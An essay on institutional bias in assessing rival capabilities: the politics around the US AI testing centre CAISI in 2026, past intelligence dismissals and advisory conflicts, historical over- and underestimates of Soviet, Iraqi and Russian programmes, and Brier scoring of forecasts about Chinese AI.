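Officials who can appoint and dismiss an agency's head rarely need to interfere with its reports, because a new director knows why the last one lost the job. Control over funding creates similar pressure. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. Because CAISI depends on a small annual grant and a loan, it has good reason not to annoy the people who renew them.

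Officials can also control who sees a report without changing its contents. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. This secrecy may be justified, but it allows selective declassification, in which officials publish the alarming findings and keep the reassuring ones secret, or do the reverse.

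Companies have influence because testers need their cooperation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these are voluntary, so a company can refuse the next test after a harsh report. The developer of an open-weight Chinese model can't, because testers can download the model without its help. This difference would lead a cautious agency to publish more about Chinese models than American ones, even if nobody ordered it to.

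Advisers may have investments in the field. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, gave up his post as the White House's AI czar in March 2026 and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Citing media reports, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes him as instrumental in delaying the June order. He dropped his opposition after officials cut the government's review period for new models from 90 days to 30. The White House has since commissioned a report on AI risks from the council. Sacks may be right that long reviews do more harm than good, but readers of that report will need to know what investments its authors hold.

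### What happened to CAISI in 2026

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, but he held the job for only four days.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to go once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's milder account, that it selected another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. This account doesn't explain why the department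 changed its mind.

The government could reasonably have worried about a director who had recently worked for a company the centre tests. A rule for former employees of every AI company would have addressed that worry. Removing one man while the government was quarrelling with his old employer looks more like a punishment, and it shows other researchers that they can lose a government job because of where they used to work.

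In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. They told CAISI to keep testing and share its results inside the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

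Most later accounts of the order, including the letters two members of Congress wrote about it, trace back to that one article and its unnamed sources.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, sent the first letter on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA had a role and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. He asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

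CAISI published again in July, with its report on GLM-5.2 and the joint British and American report on Kimi K3. Either the pause had ended or officials had made an exception for Chinese models. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director.

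On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick to complain that CAISI's newest reports no longer covered censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study them and publish "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also referred to reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. This went beyond the evidence for Fall, because the Axios article Khanna cited earlier in the letter described a resignation.

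In October the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), one of many such changes. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the State Department applied the president's preferred term even to emails and job titles. The new name therefore doesn't indicate a change in the centre's work, but the wording creates a problem for anyone who assesses threats. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. If officials also use it for ordinary chatbots, a sentence such as "China is advancing in super intelligence" sounds much more alarming than the facts behind it.

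The same month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some people outside government thought the change might bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that the centre would soften or bury findings to please the industry. Officials who report to Kratsios may also find it awkward to publish evidence against his claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Claude.

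The centre has continued to publish some research since the June order, although ABC News was reporting by November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST lists three reports on Chinese models since the order, the latest on GLM-5.3, as well as guidance on handling incidents during AI training. It lists no new evaluation of an American developer's model.

### Why reports on rivals alone mislead

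The one-sidedness predates the June order. Every model evaluation NIST has listed since the centre became CAISI in June 2025 is of a Chinese developer's model. Those reports include American models only for comparison. The centre last evaluated an American model as the subject during the Biden administration, jointly with the British.

Suppose testers examine ten Chinese and ten American models and find the same serious flaw in six of each. If they publish only the Chinese results, the public reads six accurate reports about flawed Chinese models and concludes that the flaw is specific to Chinese models. In July, testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A company choosing between Kimi K3 and an American model needs to know how well the American model's ordinary safeguards do on the same test.

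The gap in the record also lets the tested company control what people hear. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted by Mitchell in *SCOOP*). Readers had no CAISI report to check this against. The researchers may well have said so, but a company is more likely to repeat praise than criticism.

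Choosing among results on a single country causes bias too. Imagine that the average Chinese lag is six months and that individual tests scatter around it in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of two months. If an agency publishes only the tests that show a longer lag than average, the mean of its published results will be

6 + 2 × √(2/π) ≈ 7.6 months.

If it publishes only the shorter ones, the mean will be about 4.4 months. Every published figure would be genuine, but two honest readers could still reach estimates that differ by more than three months because officials had held back different halves of the evidence.

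Other publishers fill part of the gap. UK AISI reports on American models, and Transformer points out that, in documents for their summer releases, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Assessors who rely only on the American government's reports will get a more lopsided picture than those who also read the British ones.

### An agency with a side

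Official bias can understate a rival's capabilities as well as exaggerate them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties serving as the industry's main contact in government, assessing "the state of international SI competition", and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A body that both promotes American products and assesses their competitors has a reason to underrate the competitors.

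In 2026 that reason was commercial as well as patriotic. Since February, Chinese models had handled more than 30% of weekly American use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. They had averaged 11% the year before. Some cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with roughly $4 for similar American models. A report that called Chinese models weak or unsafe would help American companies win those customers back. Sacks made a similar charge against the companies, arguing that the campaign to restrict Chinese models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic.

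The same officials may want customers to think Chinese AI is weak and Congress to think it is powerful. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model may be poor value for an office and still be useful to a hacker. An assessor can compare what an agency tells each audience and check whether the test results support the differences.

### The dismissals at the National Intelligence Council

The senior analysts on the National Intelligence Council prepare the intelligence agencies' joint estimates. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. According to the Associated Press' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025), this came a week after the release of a declassified council memo that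 contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was overseeing an invasion by a Venezuelan gang. The administration had used that claim to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants.

The government presented the dismissals as a way to end politicisation. Officials told the Washington Examiner that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda, and that Gabbard was bringing the council into her office to protect it from political bias (Colorado Politics, *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*, 2025). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that such a serious charge against career officers needed supporting evidence (*Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC*, 2025).

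The public accusation against Collins did not identify an error in the memo, and an accurate finding can undermine a government's agenda. Analysts do sometimes slant their work against a government they dislike, so the official account could be true. But The New York Times reported later that May that Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked analysts to rework the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president, which makes the official account harder to accept.

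This could plausibly affect assessments of other subjects, though the effect is impossible to measure. An analyst who concludes that China is further behind or further ahead than the White House claims now has a recent example of what might happen to someone who reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Commercial interest is a more direct problem in advisory bodies. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, still owned a large stake in Google's parent company. The other members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division.

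Members of both parties chose most of the fifteen commissioners, but this doesn't guarantee a balance of interests, because Republicans and Democrats can both pick people who would gain from higher spending on AI. Congress had a sensible reason to want them, since few people outside the companies that would gain had built AI systems on a large scale.

In its March 2021 final report, the commission called China "an AI peer in many areas". It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and creating a national service to give researchers computing power and data. Four commissioners worked for companies that sell computing power. The plan could still have been good, because university researchers were short of computing power, but it needed support from people with no financial stake in it.

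CNBC reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, so the rules let a chairman invest in a field while advising the government to spend more on it.

A lawsuit helped the public learn how the commission worked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for its records in 2019, after the commission had begun meeting behind closed doors. That December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to answer requests for documents. In June 2020 he ruled that it could also be an advisory committee, which must open its meetings, rejecting the government's argument that a body could not be both.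 The commission then had to hold public meetings and release its papers, apart from secret and other exempt material.

The timing limited what the rulings could achieve, since the commission had already sent Congress an interim report by June 2020 and it closed in October 2021. Disclosure also didn't change the commission's membership. The law on advisory committees calls for a fair balance of viewpoints, but courts have often been reluctant to enforce that provision. It would have been easier to publish the members' financial interests and open the meetings from the first day.

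### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to withhold some test results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would show attackers how to do the same. Publishing the questions of a held-out benchmark ruins it. A report can also reveal what an intelligence agency knows and how it found out. Companies won't hand over unreleased models if their trade secrets might become public.

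Even publishing only a score can do harm. If an agency announces that one freely downloadable model is better at hacking than all the others, criminals learn which one to download, and no one can recall the copies. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix a weakness before the agency publishes. By this reasoning, the case for withholding results is stronger for open-weight Chinese models than for most American ones, yet the Chinese models are the ones CAISI kept publishing on.

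Withholding a free model's score for long mainly disadvantages defenders, because criminals can test the model themselves, while a hospital's IT department probably won't. The July report on Kimi K3 shows a workable compromise. The testers reported how far the model got and how often it succeeded, but did not publish its attacks.

Secrecy is hardest to defend when it has no end date, because outsiders cannot tell caution from suppression. The Wall Street Journal described one such indefinite pause. A delay of 60 days is easier to justify because it gives a company time to repair a fault.

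### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Dismissal after an unwelcome finding | A poor director is harder to remove, and a determined president may ignore the term |
| Tests and publication dates announced in advance | Dropping awkward tests or reports | Developers can prepare for named tests, and a fast-moving field may outgrow them |
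| Publication by default, with narrow redactions | Silent suppression | Reviews take staff time, and a bad redaction can leak a secret |
| Disclosure of financial interests | Hidden conflicts | The conflict remains, and some experts will refuse to serve |
| Analytic ombudsman | Complaints that never leave the office | Can investigate and report, but can't force a correction |
| Joint evaluations with allies | One government burying a result | Slower, and allies may share the same blind spots |
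| Replication by outside groups | Errors and slanted methods | Closed models need the company's permission, and outside groups have funders too |

A fixed term doesn't prevent a president from dismissing an official early. The FBI director has a ten-year term, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. A term does force the president to end it openly, which would have made the Burns affair harder to describe as a change of plan. Congress could make CAISI more secure by establishing it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee approved a bill to do this. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to take it out of NIST. Some lawmakers would prefer to move it to another department because the Commerce Department's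 main mission is economic growth.

Distance from political leaders isn't enough by itself to protect assessors, and it can keep their findings from reaching people who can act on them. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which helps the institute's findings reach such people. The institute has still kept publishing, though it deserves the same questions as American assessors about what it leaves out.

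Announcing tests in advance takes little work, and CAISI already chooses its main benchmarks before it sees results. It could also register each evaluation publicly when it begins, as medical researchers do with drug trials, listing the model's name, the tests and a date for the report. If that date passed without a report, outsiders would know that a result existed and could ask for it. For an unreleased American model, CAISI could keep the entry sealed until the company releases the model.

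Publication by default needs a rule about what officials may remove. The rule could let them withhold attack methods, unpublished test questions, intelligence sources and trade secrets. It could also let them delay disclosing that a test took place or a model's overall score, but only for a short, fixed period. Each redaction would be labelled with the reason for it, the post of the official who ordered it and an expiry date. Someone outside that official's chain of command should review it. Otherwise, officials could cite security to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

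An ombudsman is most useful when assessors face pressure from colleagues as well as superiors. American law already requires the intelligence agencies to have one. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported on how analysts had handled foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some China specialists had hesitated to describe Beijing's actions as interference because they disliked the Trump administration's policies and didn't want their work to support them. He also criticised senior officials for altering or delaying intelligence about Russia. His report exposed analysts and political leaders pushing in different directions, but it came after the election, too late for voters to use.

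Joint evaluations work as a safeguard only if each partner may publish alone. If both governments have to approve the text, the more secretive one decides what gets published. The British and American governments should agree on this before they see a result, because afterwards each will know whether it would benefit from not publishing.

Outside replication is the best protection for assessments of open-weight models, since no official can stop a university from running the same tests. For closed models, outsiders, like the government, depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. Congress could require developers above a certain size to give at least two testers access and forbid them to withdraw it because of a critical report. Companies would reasonably object to the cost and the risk of leaks, so the law would need to limit the number of testers and penalise those who disclosed secrets.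 Testers could then publish unwelcome results about American models as freely as CAISI now publishes them about Chinese models.

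## Scoring past estimates, including those that were too low

The bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction are famous overestimates, but they may be famous mainly because writers on threat inflation keep choosing them. Suppose intelligence agencies overrate 50 foreign programmes and underrate another 50. If historians write about ten of the overestimates and two of the underestimates, readers will conclude that five errors in six exaggerate the threat. Few people write books about forecasts that came true, so accurate estimates hardly appear in the record.

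The objection is a good one, and several underestimates were as large as the famous exaggerations.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1948 the CIA's director had sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and called mid-1950 "remotely possible". Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the test, found that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman announced it. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never manage it.

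The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agencies had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date they had thought possible. The error was almost four years when measured from the date they had called most probable. A forecaster who gives two dates can later pick the one that makes the error smaller, so a scorer has to decide in advance which date counts as the forecast.

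The agencies then overestimated the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs ready for use. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap collapsed in 1961, American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs soon became too low. Garthoff gives the figures:

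| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed, forecast only 600 to 900 for 1970. The analysts could already count existing launchers well, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), they reported no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers. They assumed a few hundred missiles would satisfy a country that wanted only to deter an attack, although the United States was building more than 1,000.

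In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the belief that Americans always exaggerated Soviet strength. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had published since the early 1960s with later deployments, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low.

A tally that starts in 1962 leaves out the missile gap, however, and the result also depends on which weapons it includes. In the late 1960s the agencies raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for missile defence, but the Soviets later agreed to a limit of 100. While the agencies were overestimating the number of missiles that could reach America, they underestimated the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe, expecting about 250 when the Soviets built 709.

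An estimate's score also depends on whether its error is measured as a difference or a ratio. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that the agencies underestimated ICBMs in the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them before, but that the later errors were a much smaller share of the force. The highest forecast of August 1960 was 700 launchers by mid-1963, when there were 91. The top of the 1964 range was also 700, for a year when there were 1,371. The second forecast missed by slightly more launchers, 671 compared with 609. As ratios, the first was nearly eight times the true number and the second was about half. Ratios are usually better for computing power, which can double within a year.

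### Weapons programmes that outsiders missed

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid work on biological weapons behind civilian research. According to Christopher Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), it eventually had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat from such weapons "nebulous". Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Most tallies of past estimates omit this underestimate because a word like "nebulous" can't be scored against a number.

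Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush made an Iraqi nuclear bomb sound nearer than it was, while almost everyone underestimated the size of Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 Bush suggested that Iraq was only months from a bomb, which Albright and Hibbs (1991) disputed in *Hyping the Iraqi bomb*. Inspectors then found a programme that neither side had known about, including calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to separate uranium for bombs. In *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the whole effort had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. They judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

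### Russia's army and the Rumsfeld Commission

American agencies correctly warned in the winter of 2021–22 that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they overestimated how well its army would fight. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces instead withdrew from around the city within six weeks. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in March 2022 that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. Analysts could count Russian tanks in satellite images, but they could not see how well the crews had trained or whether supplies would reach them. A single score for the whole episode would hide how good the forecast of the invasion was, or how bad the forecast of the fighting was.

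Whether the Rumsfeld Commission's estimate was right depends on how one reads it. In July 1998 the panel, chaired by former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, told Congress that North Korea and Iran could be able to strike the United States with ballistic missiles within about five years of deciding to acquire that ability, and that Americans might not know when either country had decided. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and many people thought the launch had vindicated the commission. But North Korea did not test an ICBM until July 2017.

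If the forecast meant "by 2003", it was wrong by 14 years. If the five years ran from a secret decision, no one outside Pyongyang can say when they started, so no one else can show that the forecast was wrong. The intelligence agencies had predicted more clearly in 1995 that, within 15 years, no new country would have a missile able to reach the mainland United States. Critics called that estimate complacent, and Congress created the commission partly in response, but no new country put such a missile into service in those 15 years.

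The commission's members included both Paul Wolfowitz, who had been on Team B, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a critic of missile defence, and they all signed the report. Agreement among such a mixed panel normally deserves weight, but the report's wording made agreement easier, because members who disagreed about what North Korea would do could still agree on what it might be able to do after an unknown date.

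### Which error is more common?

Published tallies disagree on whether nuclear estimates have more often been too high or too low. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research, reports that underestimates of other countries' nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes the work of Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006) found that some countries' programmes were overrated and others underrated.

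Such findings can conflict because researchers count different things. An agency might predict that ten countries will build a bomb. If only two do, but both sooner than the agency predicted, a researcher who looked just at those two would find only underestimates, while one who counted how many countries got the bomb would find a large overestimate.

No tally of past errors therefore justifies adjusting a new estimate of Chinese AI up or down by a standard amount. The Soviet cases do suggest that forecasts get much worse after the first year or two, and that agencies overcorrect. Estimates of Soviet missile forces were too high in the late 1950s and too low in the 1960s, and the underestimates then contributed to the alarm of the 1970s. But these cases come from a single rivalry and are too few to establish a general rule.

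Good Authority also reports that agencies were worse at assessing large, complex nuclear programmes and those that also produced energy. AI is a large field with mostly civilian uses, so it may be hard to assess for similar reasons.

### How to keep score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was sound. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. But across all the battles that generals rated at 70%, they should have won about seven in ten if their estimates were accurate.

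To make scoring possible, forecasters need to attach a probability to each checkable claim. The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and calculate

(f − o)².

The score is the average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here is an example with invented forecasts and outcomes:

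| Event within the year | Happened? | Alarmed analyst | Dismissive analyst | Careful analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model ranks first on a named index | No | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| A Chinese developer matches a new top American model within 60 days | Yes | 90% | 5% | 60% |
| Huawei supplies a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia | No | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Beijing announces a central AGI programme | No | 90% | 5% | 10% |
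| **Brier score** | | **0.61** | **0.23** | **0.06** |

The dismissive analyst scores slightly better than a coin flip, despite badly missing the one event that happened, because most events on the list were alarming ones that didn't happen. A list of reassuring events, such as "the Chinese lag exceeds a year", could favour the dismissive analyst less. People on both sides should agree on the questions before anyone makes a forecast.

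The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports 10% can expect a score of 0.09. Reporting 60% instead raises the expected score to 0.34.

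### How well do intelligence analysts do?

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts assigned numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had happened. The researchers excluded forecasts without a numerical probability or a clear outcome, among others, which left 1,514.

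The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events as the probability would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Leaving out the forecasts without numbers made little difference, since the score rose only to 0.097 when the researchers counted them as 50%.

The analysts were also underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. When they estimated a 75% chance, about 90% would have been more accurate. The researchers showed a simple conversion table could correct most of this underconfidence, but warned other agencies to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme.

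A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. It again found good accuracy but too little confidence, this time in forecasts that used words such as "likely". *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The volunteers forecast more accurately if they were open-minded, had training in probability and worked in teams that shared their reasoning.

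These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the same analysts could predict Chinese AI in 2030. The Canadian forecasts in the 2014 study covered about a year at most, while the worst missile forecasts covered several years. An agency should score its short and long forecasts separately, so that a good short-term record doesn't lead readers to trust its guesses about the next decade.

### Scoring old claims about Chinese AI

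Few public figures attach probabilities to what they say about China, but some have given dates or lengths of time:

| Speaker and date | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, November 2017 | China will have caught up in AI by 2020 | No Chinese language model matched OpenAI's GPT-3 that year | Overrated China |
| Eric Schmidt, November 2017 | China will be ahead by 2025 | The best Chinese models still trailed at the end of 2025 | Overrated China |
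| Nicolas Chaillan, formerly the US Air Force's software chief, October 2021 | The AI contest with China is already over | American companies went on to lead in released models | Overrated China |
| Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba, April 2024 | China is about two years behind | DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the following January | Underrated China |
| Eric Schmidt, May 2024 | America is two or three years ahead | As above | Underrated China |
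| The Cipher Brief, 2026 | The gap is two to three months | 64 to 93 days on one index; six to eight months in CAISI's tests | Depends on the measure |

The last claim comes from The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, which doesn't name a measure. If a scorer reads Schmidt's "will" in 2017 as 95%, each of his first two forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Schmidt's defenders could reply that he meant AI in general, and that China was already strong in face recognition and the number of papers it published. His forecast that China would dominate the industry by 2030 is still open.

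The gap was probably already smaller in the spring of 2024 than Tsai and Schmidt thought. They could say that it was two years then and closed afterward, but that would mean Chinese developers covered about 29 months of American progress in nine months.

Schmidt erred in both directions within seven years, so a speaker's reputation as a hawk or a sceptic is a poor guide to their next error. The table contains only a few well-known remarks, so it can't show which error is more common. Finding out would require collecting and scoring every dated claim from a fixed set of sources, such as all congressional testimony on AI since 2017.

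### Put the caution in the decision

Many officials defend high estimates as prudent. According to Garthoff, the reasoning during the Cold War was that underestimating the worst threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. This is a reason to take precautions against unlikely dangers, but not to call them likely.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. It pays whenever

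p × 100 > 10,

which means whenever the probability p is above 10%. An analyst who thinks the danger has a 15% chance can report 15%, and the government should still buy the precaution. If the analyst reports 60% to make sure of it, the government may also buy a second precaution against the same loss that costs 50. At the true probability, that one prevents an expected loss of only 15. The analyst knew about the first decision, but other people will use the same number for decisions the analyst never hears of.

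Precautions can also have harmful side effects. A ban on chip exports, for example, may slow Chinese developers now but also push Beijing to build its own chip industry sooner. If a rival's reaction would add another 15 to the cost, the precaution is worth taking only when the probability of the loss is above 25%. If the precaution would also prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 50%.

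Rivals' reactions are hard to predict. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years, which looks like a response. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) says that each country followed the other's programmes "almost desperately", but it also reports Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. Governments also build weapons for domestic reasons. An assessor should therefore estimate the rival's likely reaction separately, with a range, instead of assuming that there will be none or that it will cancel the benefit.

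The search for the Soviet bomb shows that a cheap precaution can work well even when the forecast is wrong. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought a Soviet bomb was still ten years away. Lewis Strauss, a new member of the Atomic Energy Commission, nevertheless asked that month whether the United States had any way to detect a test. The Air Force later built a monitoring system that included aircraft with filters to catch radioactive dust. The system's first 111 alerts came from earthquakes and other natural events, but the 112th, on a flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949, came from the Soviet bomb.
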